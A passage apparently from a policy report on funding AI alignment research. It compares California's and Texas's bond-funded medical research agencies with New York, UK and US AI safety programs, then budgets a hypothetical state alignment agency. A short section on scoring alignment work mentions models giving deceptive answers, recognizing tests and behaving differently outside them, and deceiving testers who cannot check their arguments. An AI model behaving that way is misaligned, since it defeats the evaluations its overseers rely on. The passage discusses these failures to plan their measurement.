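CPRIT reports far more trials than CIRM, but the agencies probably aren't counting the same thing. CPRIT's "trials or studies" average 190 people, while CIRM's trials average 37. Cell and gene therapy trials are often very small, and some of CPRIT's studies may not test a treatment at all. Each trial also counts as one whether the agency paid for all of it or only one hospital's part, and whether or not the treatment worked.

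CIRM's trainees include both high school summer interns and postdoctoral researchers. CPRIT also claims 9.89 million "prevention services," a total that combines clinical services such as cancer screening with education and training. An agency can easily increase a total that mixes such different things by doing more of the cheapest one.

The scientists CPRIT recruited are a more impressive result, but part of what Texas gained was lost by the places they left. The Perryman Group highlights James Allison, who moved to MD Anderson with a $10 million CPRIT grant in 2011 and won a Nobel Prize in 2018. He did the key research for the prize at Berkeley in the 1990s, before CPRIT existed.

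Follow-on investment may be a stricter test because investors risk their own money, but it doesn't isolate an agency's contribution. CIRM's $1.64 billion total includes $224 million that one company raised by selling shares on the stock market, and buyers of those shares were investing in all the company's drugs, including those CIRM never supported. Four deals related to one inherited immune disorder account for $511 million of the total. An agency can also raise this figure by choosing companies that investors already like.

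Royalties are much harder to inflate, since the state either receives the money or doesn't. In 2020 the Legislative Analyst's Office put California's income from CIRM-funded inventions at roughly $350,000. Lewis's 2026 presentation groups royalties with other money that has come back to CIRM: recovered grants, interest, loan repayments and donations. The total is about $750 million at most. Even if all of it were royalties, it would be only 15 percent of the $5.03 billion CIRM had awarded by March 2026.

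Research can succeed without earning much in royalties. A cheap cure for a rare disease could greatly help patients and earn the state almost nothing. But the 2004 campaign promised Californians much of their money back, and they haven't received it.

### Approved treatments

Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the closest thing to what the campaigns promised. In March 2026, 21 years after it began, CIRM announced the first approval of a treatment it had funded. The treatment, Kresladi, is a gene therapy for a rare disorder that leaves children unable to fight infections. CIRM said in *First therapy funded by California taxpayer dollars is approved* (2026) that it had put $5.9 million into a trial site at UCLA, which treated six of the nine patients. All nine were alive a year after treatment.

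The UCLA site cost CIRM about $980,000 per child, slightly more than the crude average for all its participants, and few people would call that a waste. But the FDA approved the gene therapy under its accelerated process, and longer follow-up still has to confirm the benefit, according to UCLA Health's *FDA approves gene therapy for severe leukocyte adhesion deficiency-I*. Capitol Weekly put the number of potential patients at several hundred worldwide.

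Whether Kresladi was CIRM's first approved treatment depends on how much an agency must contribute to get credit. A San Francisco Chronicle editorial quoted in BioEdge's *The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine gets a second lease on life* had already said in 2020 that state money supported research behind two approved cancer drugs. A year earlier, Allday had written that no approved therapies had come from CIRM-funded science. A list of approvals doesn't show whether an early laboratory grant was essential to a drug or made little difference.

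CIRM had hoped for another approval in 2026, for a cell therapy to treat Duchenne muscular dystrophy. It had invested $3.4 million in work by the therapy's developer, the San Diego company Capricor. In November the FDA rejected the treatment for the second time since 2025 (Wu 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). The FDA accused the company of "serious data integrity violations," including breaking the rules meant to hide which patients got the treatment and changing the planned statistical analysis afterwards. Until then, a list of trials would have shown no sign of these alleged problems.

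CPRIT can claim some credit for Peloton's kidney cancer drug, belzutifan, although reviewers never scored that grant. An approved drug is much better evidence than a trial or a paper, but each agency has so few approved drugs that one lucky or unlucky decision changes its whole record.

### Jobs and multipliers

The largest claims for both agencies come from economic-impact studies. CIRM paid for Wei and Rose's study, which cost $206,000 together with a companion study of health benefits, according to California Stem Cell Report (2019). CIRM released the results shortly before an expected ballot measure for more money, according to a news article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

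Wei and Rose, both economists at the University of Southern California, used an input-output model, which follows spending from one industry to the next. A laboratory spends its grant on salaries and equipment. The equipment supplier buys parts and pays its own staff, who spend their wages in shops and restaurants. Suppose f lists the first round of spending in each industry, and A records how much each industry buys from the others per dollar of sales. Total sales are then:

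x = f + Af + A²f + … = (I − A)^−1 f

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. If each dollar of sales led to another 46 cents of sales in California, for example, the rounds of sales would add up to 1 / (1 − 0.46), or about $1.85. Wei and Rose's estimate for CIRM's grants is close to that, at $1.86 of sales per dollar.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the research discovers. A laboratory whose experiments all fail supports as many jobs as one that cures diabetes, provided they buy the same things. Wei and Rose's totals also don't subtract the jobs that the money would have supported if California had spent it on schools or left it with taxpayers.

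Their model also assumes that laboratories can always find more workers and supplies. Wei and Rose acknowledged this but thought it had no major influence on the results. That's doubtful for a field with few trained scientists, where a laboratory may use a new grant to hire someone away from another project, and it would be even more doubtful for alignment research.

Wei and Rose define a job as one person working full time for one year, so someone who spends ten years in a CIRM-funded laboratory counts as ten jobs. Their total of 56,549 jobs covers 2005 to 2023, an average of about 3,000 people at work at any time. About 12,500 of those jobs were forecasts for the years after 2018. CIRM's *New Report Says Stem Cell Agency Produces Measurable Economic Benefits for California* (2019) describes these years of work as "tens of thousands of new jobs."

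Wei and Rose concluded that CIRM had "paid handsome dividends," including in taxes. But they estimated that it generated $641 million in state and local taxes, only 24 cents for each dollar of its grants, and the state also has to pay interest on the bonds.

According to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Schaeffer study shows public investment in stem cell research makes economic sense*, both economists later helped estimate the value of better health using a simulation of older Americans. Health is much closer to what Californians voted for. But by its own count, CIRM had no approved therapy at the time, so the estimate depended on guesses about which treatments would eventually work.

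#### The $203 return in Texas

The Perryman Group's headline figure for CPRIT is far larger, at $203.07 of economic activity in 2024 for every dollar invested. The company built and maintains the model behind that figure. Its founder, M. Ray Perryman, has also promoted this kind of agency. *DPRIT* (Perryman, 2025) argued for the Texas dementia fund two months before the vote.

More than half of the $203.07 comes from counting the same value more than once. The figure is the sum of sales at every stage, so the price of a chemical counts once when a supplier sells it and again as part of the price of the drug made from it. The study's measure of output, which avoids this, is $98.53 per dollar.

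Most of that comes from downstream benefits, such as new companies and better health. The Perryman Group credits CPRIT's programs with $27.1 billion of output and 224,575 jobs in 2024, but $672 million and 7,640 jobs when downstream benefits are excluded. About 97 percent of the benefit depends on estimates of what the research and screening led to. Those estimates are based partly on typical returns to medical research, so they partly assume the returns that a study of CPRIT should measure.

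The $98.53 return also looks miscalculated. Dividing $27.1 billion by $98.53 gives $275 million, about what CPRIT awards in one year, but the benefits in 2024 came from around 15 years of grants. The Perryman Group would have found a much smaller return if it had divided those benefits by everything CPRIT had spent.

Unlike Wei and Rose, The Perryman Group tried to account for other uses of the money, but its deduction was very small. It credits CPRIT with $22.6 billion in state taxes since the agency began, then subtracts about $500 million for what the state might have gained by spending CPRIT's several billion dollars of public funding in other ways.

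The study also notes that bioscience manufacturing jobs have grown by 37.5 percent in Texas since 2010, compared with 16.4 percent nationally. In California they grew by only 10.9 percent, even though the state had CIRM. The comparison probably shows very little about either agency, because the reasoning that credits CPRIT for Texas's faster growth would also blame CIRM for California's slower growth.

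### What would have happened anyway

To judge an agency, you need to know its additionality, meaning the research that happened because of its grants and wouldn't have happened without them. For any one project:

additional effect = result with the grant − result without the grant

Nobody can observe what a funded project would have produced without its grant, so economists compare it with similar projects that didn't get funding, ideally for reasons unrelated to their quality.

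Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied small companies that applied for energy research grants from the US Department of Energy. Officials had ranked the applicants, so Howell could compare companies just above the funding cutoff with those just below it. An early grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from about 10 percent to 19 percent. An agency that counted follow-on investment in the usual way would take credit for all 19 of every 100 grant recipients that got venture capital, although about ten of them would have got it anyway.

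Paper counts can be even more misleading. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) made a similar comparison for National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants and found that a typical grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one extra paper over five years, a 7 percent increase. One likely reason is that many scientists who narrowly missed a grant found money elsewhere and kept working.

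Grants look more valuable in studies that follow their effects beyond the recipients. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, used a quirk in how NIH awards money. Committees organized by scientific field score the proposals, but institutes organized by disease pay for them. A proposal's score depends on its rank within its committee, so a good one can go unfunded if the unrelated proposals reviewed with it happen to be unusually strong. Equally promising areas of research therefore get different amounts of money.

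Azoulay and colleagues compared such areas and found that each extra $10 million led to between two and three more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. About half of the patents concerned diseases other than the one funded. This is a good argument against judging an agency only by its target disease and against fixed disease quotas like those in Proposition 38.

Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied the Department of Energy's grants to small companies and found that most of the benefit went to people who never received a grant. Some states add their own money when a local company wins a grant, so some technologies get more funding just because of where the winners are based. By comparing technologies that got more and less of this extra money, Myers and Lanahan estimated that for every patent by a grantee, others produced three more.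 About 60 percent of those extra patents were in the United States.

Together, these studies are good evidence that public research grants can produce innovations that wouldn't otherwise exist, and much better evidence than either impact study. They also show that when a state pays for research by itself, much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Californian taxpayers might reasonably object to that in energy or medicine, but in alignment research it is mostly an advantage, because a method only protects people if companies everywhere use it.

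#### Evidence on CIRM and CPRIT

Nobody seems to have published a causal estimate of how either agency affected treatments, patents or health. The Institute of Medicine's review of CIRM didn't attempt one, and its scope didn't include a detailed evaluation of the agency's scientific impact.

*Assessing State Stem Cell Programs in the United States* (Alberta, Levine and colleagues, 2015) tracked papers on human embryonic stem cells. California's share of these papers rose after CIRM started making grants, which suggests that CIRM affected where the research happened. It is weaker evidence that CIRM increased the total amount of research, because a state's share also rises when scientists move there.

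CIRM could measure the effect of its grants much better with records it already has. In one round in 2025, 327 researchers applied and 24 won, according to Capitol Weekly. Some of the rejected applicants must have been almost as good as the winners, and CIRM could follow these near-misses and the winners for ten years. Its new screening method also lets it break ties at random, which would give an even cleaner comparison if there were enough ties. The main obstacle is that rejected applicants would have to agree to share their later results.

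An alignment agency would have particular reason to check whether its grants fund work that wouldn't happen otherwise, because a few philanthropists already fund much of the field. If the state pays for a project that Coefficient Giving would have supported, the benefit is whatever Coefficient does with the money it saves, which could be valuable or much less promising. The state would probably add more by funding good proposals that the large donors had turned down.

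### Scoring alignment research

An agency could score some alignment research even without an equivalent of FDA approval. Anthropic's August 2026 study of AI agents, for example, used countable failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers measured how often a small model failed before and after each fix, which let them compare the agents' methods with human experts' ideas on the same scale.

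A state could report its grantees' results in the same way, with some precautions. Suppose a new method reduces deceptive answers from 20 percent to 5 percent on a public test, but only from 20 percent to 14 percent on a secret test of the same failure. Only 6 of the 15 points of improvement, or 40 percent, carried over. The rest may come from tuning the method to the public questions. The agency should publish the 6-point improvement and check that the model is still useful, because a model can avoid deceptive answers by refusing every question.

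Rare failures are much harder to score. If a model fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million tests without a failure. Even then, the result would cover only situations like those tested, and a model that recognizes a test might behave differently outside it.

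| Goal | What an agency could count | What it still wouldn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce a known failure | Change in the failure rate on a secret test | Whether the fix works on larger models |
| Find hidden flaws | Share of deliberately planted flaws that a method detects | Whether real flaws resemble planted ones |
| Explain how a model works | Correct predictions of how a specific change will affect its behavior | Whether the explanation covers the dangerous behavior |
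| Train researchers | People still doing alignment research three years later | How many would have entered the field anyway |
| Prevent a catastrophe | Nothing directly | Whether the research made any difference |

The last row matters most to voters and is the hardest to score. Theoretical work is also hard to score, because it may be years before anyone builds a system that could show whether a theory was right.

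Scores will also be least reliable when models become more capable than the people testing them. A test of deception works if the tester knows the truth. If a model produces a long scientific argument that no human can check, a low rate of detected deception might mean the model is honest or that it deceives people well.

### The pull of countable targets

CIRM's current goals show how hard it is to choose a good target. The agency wants to bring four to seven rare-disease projects to the point of applying for FDA approval, and 15 to 20 other therapies to late-stage trials. These goals are sensible in one respect, since CIRM can't control the FDA's decisions. But an application like Capricor's would count as a success even after two rejections. CIRM could also reach its target for late-stage trials by choosing treatments already close to that stage, which companies are most likely to pay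 for themselves.

An alignment agency would have the same incentive to favor work on failures that are easy to measure. AI agents can already work on these, so a grantee with enough computing power could produce an impressive list of improvements for each annual report. But much of this work might happen without state funding, since companies already want to fix failures that annoy customers, such as sycophancy. Research on failures that nobody yet knows how to measure may need public money more, but it would add nothing to the list for years.

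Counting nothing would be worse, because an agency could then describe any grant as a success. It would make more sense to score individual projects that have a clear measure, without setting a target for the total. For theoretical work, grantees could write down in advance what they expect to find and what result would prove them wrong. The agency could then pay other laboratories to repeat the most important experiments. Setting aside 2 percent of a $100 million annual budget would provide $2 million a year for this and for following up with rejected applicants.

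## What governments already fund in AI safety research

A state can fund AI safety research without voter approval. In 2026, New York opened the closest thing yet to a state alignment agency, using a donation and money from its public university system. California has a law about planning a public computing cluster, and the UK and US governments also have programs. None of these efforts gives alignment researchers a budget close to CIRM's.

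### The New York center

Binghamton University, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY), houses the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the center in January 2026 with $30 million from donors and $25 million from SUNY. Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg, led the donors. *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (Office of Governor Hochul, 2026) described it as the first independent AI research center at any public university in the country.

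The center launched on November 10. More than 80 scientists from across the state will take part while staying at their own institutions. According to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), they will test frontier models independently and do basic research. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) lists alignment, hardware security, the behavior of AI agents and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) as research areas. The center will also work on uses of AI in medicine and infrastructure, so alignment will get only part of the money.

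From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they manage serious risks. Hochul's office hopes the center's researchers will scrutinize them, according to a Politico report excerpted in Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). This could be one of the center's most useful jobs, because a state office with few technical staff can't easily tell a serious framework from a vague one.

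If the center spent the whole $30 million gift on 80 scientists over five years, each would get $75,000 a year, less than the full cost of one postdoctoral researcher. SUNY's $25 million is capital money, which normally pays for buildings and equipment. The state is also adding operating support, which will have to pay for many salaries if the scientists are to do much more than they already were.

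Recruiting has been slow too. In January SUNY and Binghamton promised an immediate national search for leaders, but the center launched almost ten months later with two interim co-directors. They are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, whose main job is running research at Columbia (Newsroom America, *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director*, 2026).

#### Whether the state borrowed its share

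Hochul's office called the $25 million a "research capital investment" but didn't say whether the state would borrow it. If it did, voters had no say, because New York pays for much of its university construction with bonds that public authorities sell without a statewide vote. Borrowing this way avoids an expensive campaign but leaves researchers with no voter-approved sum to rely on when the first $25 million runs out.

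The capital money came with at least one condition, which is that Binghamton will change its branding to fit SUNY's name and logo more closely. This condition is harmless, but a government can also attach other conditions to research money.

### Empire AI

The center's scientists will use Empire AI, a computing cluster in Buffalo shared by ten New York universities and research institutions. Hochul proposed it in 2024, and that spring's state budget included $275 million for it, according to SUNY (2024). Public and private funding has since passed $500 million.

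Empire AI started quickly because the Simons Foundation, which supports basic science, donated its first computing system. *Governor Hochul Launches First Phase of Empire AI* (Office of Governor Hochul, 2024) announced that research would begin about six months after the budget. By August 2026, the donated system had supported more than 130 projects.

A $40 million supercomputer called Beta came online the same month. *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (Office of Governor Hochul, 2026) reports that Beta has 11 times the first system's capacity for training models and 40 times its capacity for running them. The state expects to complete the permanent, full-size facility by the end of 2027, more than three and a half years after the first budget.

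Safety researchers will have to share this computing power with other users. When Beta opened, more than 300 projects were already waiting for it, in fields such as health care, climate science and manufacturing. If safety work got a tenth of the machine, that would be equivalent to a $4 million computer, which is enough for many experiments on open-weight models but far too little to train a model like the ones the leading companies sell.

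### How independent the New York center is

Secunda led the group that gave most of the center's announced money, and he also chairs the board of Empire AI, which supplies its computing. If the center displeased him, it could worry about losing both future donations and its priority for computing time. There's no evidence that Secunda has tried to influence the research, and he doesn't control Empire AI alone. It is a nonprofit whose board includes representatives of the state and the universities, according to CNYBJ, a regional business newspaper. Still, the center would be safer with a rule barring its main donor from decisions about its computing time.

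Bloomberg has trained a language model for finance but doesn't compete with the frontier developers, so Secunda's connection to the company is a fairly minor concern. The other donors are harder to assess because the January announcement named only Secunda and his family. A donor with a large stake in an AI company would have much the same conflict of interest as a board member who owned its shares.

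Neither that announcement nor Binghamton University's *AI Responsibility and Research*, the center's web page, mentions a governing board for the center, a conflict-of-interest policy or a limit on company money. New York's ethics law covers Binghamton's staff, who are state employees, but many of the 80 scientists work for private universities, which have their own rules. A professor who gets free computing credits from a developer might help to test that developer's models, unless their university or the center objected. CIRM did publish its recusal rules, although its critics thought they were inadequate.

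The center planned its first summit for two days after the launch. Binghamton University's *Fall Summit* describes an invitation-only event for researchers and "government and industry partners," funded by the center, Secunda and the state. Because the money was public and philanthropic, companies didn't have to sponsor the event to attend. It makes sense for the center to talk to industry, but it should publish which companies it works with and on what terms.

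The center will also depend on companies for access to unreleased models. The RAISE Act mainly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents, which doesn't let researchers examine the models themselves.

The center could still be influenced by the governor even if it is independent of companies. Its co-directors are bringing the scientists together "at the Governor's direction." Hochul launched it with a complaint that the federal government "fails to act" and a promise to hold "big tech accountable." A finding that a company's model was dangerous would suit that message, but a finding that the RAISE Act's safety frameworks were useless would not. Secunda's gift may help because it gives the center some money that a governor can't cut.

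### California's unfunded cluster

California has a law that calls for a plan for something like Empire AI. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), best known for requiring large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, also describes a public cloud computing cluster called CalCompute. The cluster would support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" by fostering research that benefits the public and giving more people access to computing. SB 53 doesn't reserve any of it for safety research, so an alignment laboratory would have to compete with other users for time.

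A consortium of 14 people would design CalCompute:

| Members | Seats |
| --- | --- |
| Representatives of universities, other academic research institutions and national laboratories | 4 |
| Representatives of labor organizations | 3 |
| Ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest representatives | 3 |
| Experts in technology and AI | 4 |

Their report, due by January 1, 2027, must cover the cluster's cost, possible funding sources, governance and a way to decide who gets to use it. The consortium then dissolves.

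AI companies could have a role at both stages. SB 53 doesn't bar their employees from serving as the technical experts. Under the bill, the cluster would preferably be within the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it. The report must at least describe any proposed partnerships with technology companies, so legislators would know about them before deciding whether to build the cluster.

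None of this takes effect until the budget or some "other measure" provides money for it, and SB 53 provided none. Nobody seems to have reported such an appropriation. Without one, the consortium does not legally exist and the January deadline does not apply. In August 2026 the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in an official list of reports due to the legislature, showed the deadline but no report. The report wasn't due yet, so work may already have started. But the governor had signed SB 53 eleven months earlier, and New York's cluster was running within eleven months of its first budget.

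The phrase "other measure" leaves room for a later bond act to pay for CalCompute, although computers are a poor fit for long-term borrowing.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests and requires the office to limit access to staff who need them. There are good security reasons for these restrictions, but they keep alignment researchers the state might fund from reading evidence about unreleased models that they would like to have.

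SB 813, another California AI law, entered the statute book on September 9, 2026, and it probably doesn't fund research either. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* gives its official title, which refers only to a new chapter of the Government Code "relating to artificial intelligence." The titles of California bills that spend money normally include "making an appropriation therefor," and this one doesn't. Senator Jerry McNerney's original proposal concerned private bodies that would certify AI developers' safety practices, which is closer to auditing than to research.

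### Two British funds

The UK funds outside researchers through competitive grants, so its programs resemble CIRM more than New York's center does. The government's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. Researchers submit proposals, which experts review. In February 2026, the institute announced awards to 60 projects. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, or roughly $36 million.

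Some of that growth came from AI companies. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the original backers, along with the Canadian government and several philanthropies. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, with OpenAI contributing about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total.

Pooling the money makes it harder for a company to reward a friendly professor or punish a critical one, because the institute chooses the grantees. It also makes companies pay for some of the research that their products make necessary. But the fund would shrink if companies stopped contributing, so its grantees aren't fully independent of them. A government could reduce this problem by asking companies to pay several years of contributions in advance, without refunds.

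The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), modeled partly on DARPA, has a larger program called Safeguarded AI, with a budget of £59 million (roughly $78 million) in public funds. The original idea was to build a mathematical model of the setting in which an AI system will work, define what counts as safe there, and have the AI produce a proof that its plan meets that definition. A much simpler program could then check the proof. This approach would suit an electricity grid better than a general chatbot, because engineers can describe the grid's safe limits precisely.

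A program director at ARIA shapes the research and has a large say in which teams get money, much as the program managers described earlier would. ARIA began inviting proposals in 2024 and had funded its first teams within about a year. The law that created the agency prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years, but they still set its budget, so any particular program is less protected than the agency itself.

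### The US federal center

The main US government body for testing AI models has been much less stable. It was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Congress gave the federal AI security center up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center's main job is assessing models, so little of this could reach outside researchers as grants. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill to authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew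 how much the center needed. Passing the bill wouldn't guarantee even the $20 million, because Congress must vote separately to provide the money it authorizes.

The center has also had trouble keeping a leader. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that Fall resigned as director in July after three months, and that the head of the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over temporarily. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the center.

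The Associated Press reported in November that staff at the US center for AI safety were already answering informally to a White House office. PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026) and ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026) carried the story, and ABC News added that the center was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

A White House official told The Information that there had been coordination problems, and some of the center's results may be too sensitive to publish. But outside researchers can't check or build on an evaluator's work if it publishes none of it. No AI company had to interfere for results to go unpublished, because a public body can be strictly independent of companies and still need politicians' permission to publish. A state agency's right to publish would therefore have to bind the governor too.

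Congress may do more for academic computing. The same House committee voted 29 to 0 to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This pilot program gives researchers computing power and data. The National Science Foundation is also funding regional computing hubs, and Hochul's office said Empire AI inspired them.

Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a broader bill that would establish both the center and the research resource in law and override many state AI laws. The override wouldn't normally stop a state from making research grants, but it could end the reporting duties that would give New York's researchers safety frameworks to study.

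### Compared with the bond-funded agencies

| Program | Money | Time taken | Who could cut it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIRM | $8.5 billion in bonds | 17 months from the vote to the first training grants | Voters, by refusing a renewal |
| CPRIT | $6 billion in bonds | About two years from the vote to the first grants | Voters or the Texas Legislature |
| New York center | $55 million plus state support | Almost ten months from the announcement to the launch | Donors or the state |
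| Empire AI | More than $500 million, for all fields | About six months from the budget to the first research | The state or donors |
| CalCompute | None reported | Not started | The California Legislature |
| Alignment Project (UK) | £27 million | Under seven months from the call to the first awards | Ministers or co-funders |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | About a year from the first call to funded teams | ARIA or ministers |
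| US federal center | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Mainly tests models itself | Congress or the White House |

The British times start when researchers could apply, after officials had already found the money and designed the programs, while CIRM's starts with the vote, before it had any staff. Even so, the Alignment Project chose 60 projects in less than half the time CIRM took to fund 16 training grants, partly because opponents of the Alignment Project had no bonds or election to challenge in court.

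Philanthropy also explains some of the speed. Empire AI began on equipment that the Simons Foundation paid for, much as private foundations helped CIRM make its first grants. A government that wants to start quickly may need a donor to fund the first stage, even if taxpayers later provide most of the money.

The bond-funded agencies have far more money than government AI safety programs. Funding for the New York center, the two British funds and one year of the US center totals about $180 million, most of it spread over several years. CIRM budgeted almost four times as much for research in 2026–27 alone. Including Empire AI would raise the AI safety total a lot, but most of its users aren't studying AI safety.

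Small sums can still matter because the field is small. If the Alignment Project divided all £27 million among its first 60 projects, the average award would be £450,000, enough to pay a small team for a year or two. An agency with CIRM's budget could make more than a thousand awards of that size every year, but there probably aren't that many alignment teams worth funding.

Bond money is formally more secure than the US center's budget, which comes up for a vote every year, or money from Secunda's group, which doesn't have to give again. But voter approval didn't stop Texas legislators from threatening CPRIT's funding after its scandal, or a lawsuit from freezing the state's dementia fund. ARIA's ten-year guarantee offers a different kind of security, which a legislature could copy without borrowing.

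## What a voter-approved alignment research agency would look like

Nobody has drafted a bond measure for alignment research, so the agency described here is hypothetical. Suppose Californians approve $1 billion in bonds, and the new agency spends $100 million a year for ten years. Taxpayers would repay about $74 million a year for 20 years at 4 percent interest.

### One year's budget

| Item | Yearly sum | What it pays for |
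| --- | --- | --- |
| Administration and grant review | $8 million | About 25 staff, plus outside scientists' time |
| Checks on results | $2 million | Repeating important experiments and following up rejected applicants |
| Reserve | $10 million | Lawsuits, price rises and urgent new questions |
| Grants | $80 million | Researchers and their computing |

Spending eight percent on administration would be hard to defend in a campaign. Proposition 38, the immunology bond, caps state administration at 2 percent of its money, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. That cap allows $168 million on an $8.4 billion bond, but it would allow only $2 million a year for the agency proposed here. A small agency still needs a lawyer, a compliance officer and competent reviewers, so copying the cap would leave it about as badly supervised as CPRIT was in 2012.

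The reserve is cheaper than it looks, because the agency can hold it as permission to borrow instead of cash.

#### How many researchers $80 million supports

If each researcher costs s a year to employ and uses c of computing, the agency can support:

N = $80 million / (s + c)

We assume s is $300,000, which covers a salary of about $190,000 plus benefits and overhead. The best recent figure for c comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reported that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, twice the cost of employing the researcher. The agency could therefore support about 89 researchers and would spend $53 million of its $80 million on AI use.

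The result depends heavily on the daily figure. The last row uses the top of the range that *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives for AI researchers' spending on coding agents.

| AI use per researcher per day | Cost per year | Researchers supported | Share of grant money spent on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 267 | 0% |
| $240 | $60,000 | 222 | 17% |
| $1,200 | $300,000 | 133 | 50% |
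| $2,400 | $600,000 | 89 | 67% |
| $4,800 | $1.2 million | 53 | 80% |
| $23,000 | $5.75 million | 13 | 95% |

OpenAI's median is probably too high for many alignment researchers. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and a theorist needs fewer agents than someone who trains frontier models. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. But the figure doesn't include the chips researchers need for their own experiments. Adding $100,000 per researcher for chips would cut the number of researchers from 89 to 80.

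The figure is also changing too fast to plan around. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured recent use by OpenAI's researchers at the prices outside customers pay. Three more doublings from $2,400 per researcher per day would leave the agency able to support 16 people. This growth can't last, since twelve doublings would bring the daily cost to nearly $10 million per researcher. But any split between salaries and computing that a sponsor wrote into a 2028 measure would probably be wrong by the time the agency made its first grant.

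#### Whether the AI use is worth buying

To justify the cost of the agents, 89 researchers using them would have to produce as much as 267 researchers without them, or three times as much per person. In general, output per researcher would have to rise by a factor of (s + c)/s, where s is the cost of a researcher and c is the cost of that researcher's agents.

OpenAI reported that in October its agents finished 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If agents did 46 percent of a researcher's total work, and checking it took no time, output would rise by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.46), or about 1.85. By that crude estimate, AI use is worth up to about $1,000 a day, well below OpenAI's median use. The gain would also vary by task. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those involving writing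 code to serve models.

This calculation may undervalue the agents, because researchers can also use them to run experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried. It also assumes that the agency could hire another 178 good people if it bought no AI. If it couldn't, heavy AI use would be a sensible way to get more research from the staff it had.

Much of the $53 million would go to the companies whose models the grantees study. The state would be a customer of the AI companies as well as a check on them, and its grantees would depend on those companies for pricing and account access. The agency could reduce this dependence by paying for closed models only when an open-weight model wouldn't suffice.

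### Whether the field could absorb the money

A September 2025 count found about 620 people working full time at organizations that do technical AI safety research, a slightly broader field than alignment. Excluding staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta leaves about 530. The agency's 89 researchers would equal 17 percent of that number, and 267 would equal half.

The count is rough because it includes some people who don't do research and misses many academics who don't describe their work as AI safety. It listed ten people at one university center, where a researcher put the number at about 18. The growth in safety papers at major machine learning conferences also suggests a larger pool of researchers. The number of papers rose more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, while the staff of safety organizations, growing at about 21 percent a year, would have roughly quadrupled.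 Some of those papers probably describe ordinary reliability work, but a few hundred people couldn't have written them all.

If the group of 530 also grew by 21 percent a year, it would reach about 1,140 by 2029 and add around 240 more the following year. An agency could find 89 researchers in a field that size, but most people in it already have jobs, and private funders expected to provide about $1.85 billion for AI safety in 2026, more than 18 times the agency's yearly budget. If the agency only hired people away from existing nonprofits, it would change who pays for their research without adding much to it. It could still make some of that research more independent, which is a better reason to have the agency than the number of researchers it would support.

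#### Training people, as CIRM did

CIRM also started in a small field and enlarged it. Its first 16 training grants supported 169 fellows at about $230,000 per fellow. In *California Voters to Decide Future of Stem Cell Funding Agency*, Zimmer credits CIRM with helping make the state a hub for stem cell science.

CIRM's spending on training is more worth copying than its spending on buildings, because alignment researchers can work in ordinary offices and a computing cluster would soon be out of date.

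Suppose the agency spent $12 million of its $80 million on fellowships at $120,000 a year, including some AI use. It could support 100 fellows at a time, and the remaining $68 million would pay for about 76 researchers instead of 89. That looks worthwhile if even a third of the fellows stay in independent research. Fellowships for statisticians, security specialists and mathematicians who could retrain within a year would probably produce researchers sooner than doctoral programs. AI companies would hire some of the best fellows, which might make their models safer but wouldn't give the public more independent researchers.

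An alignment agency might start slowly, as CIRM did, and spend $50 million in each of its first two years and $112.5 million in each of the next eight. That would suit a growing field, but forecasts of very capable AI within a few years are a reason to spend early. The measure should set no yearly quota, because an agency required to spend $100 million in its first year will fund weak proposals to reach the total.

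### Limits on what a state can do

#### Keeping the money in-state

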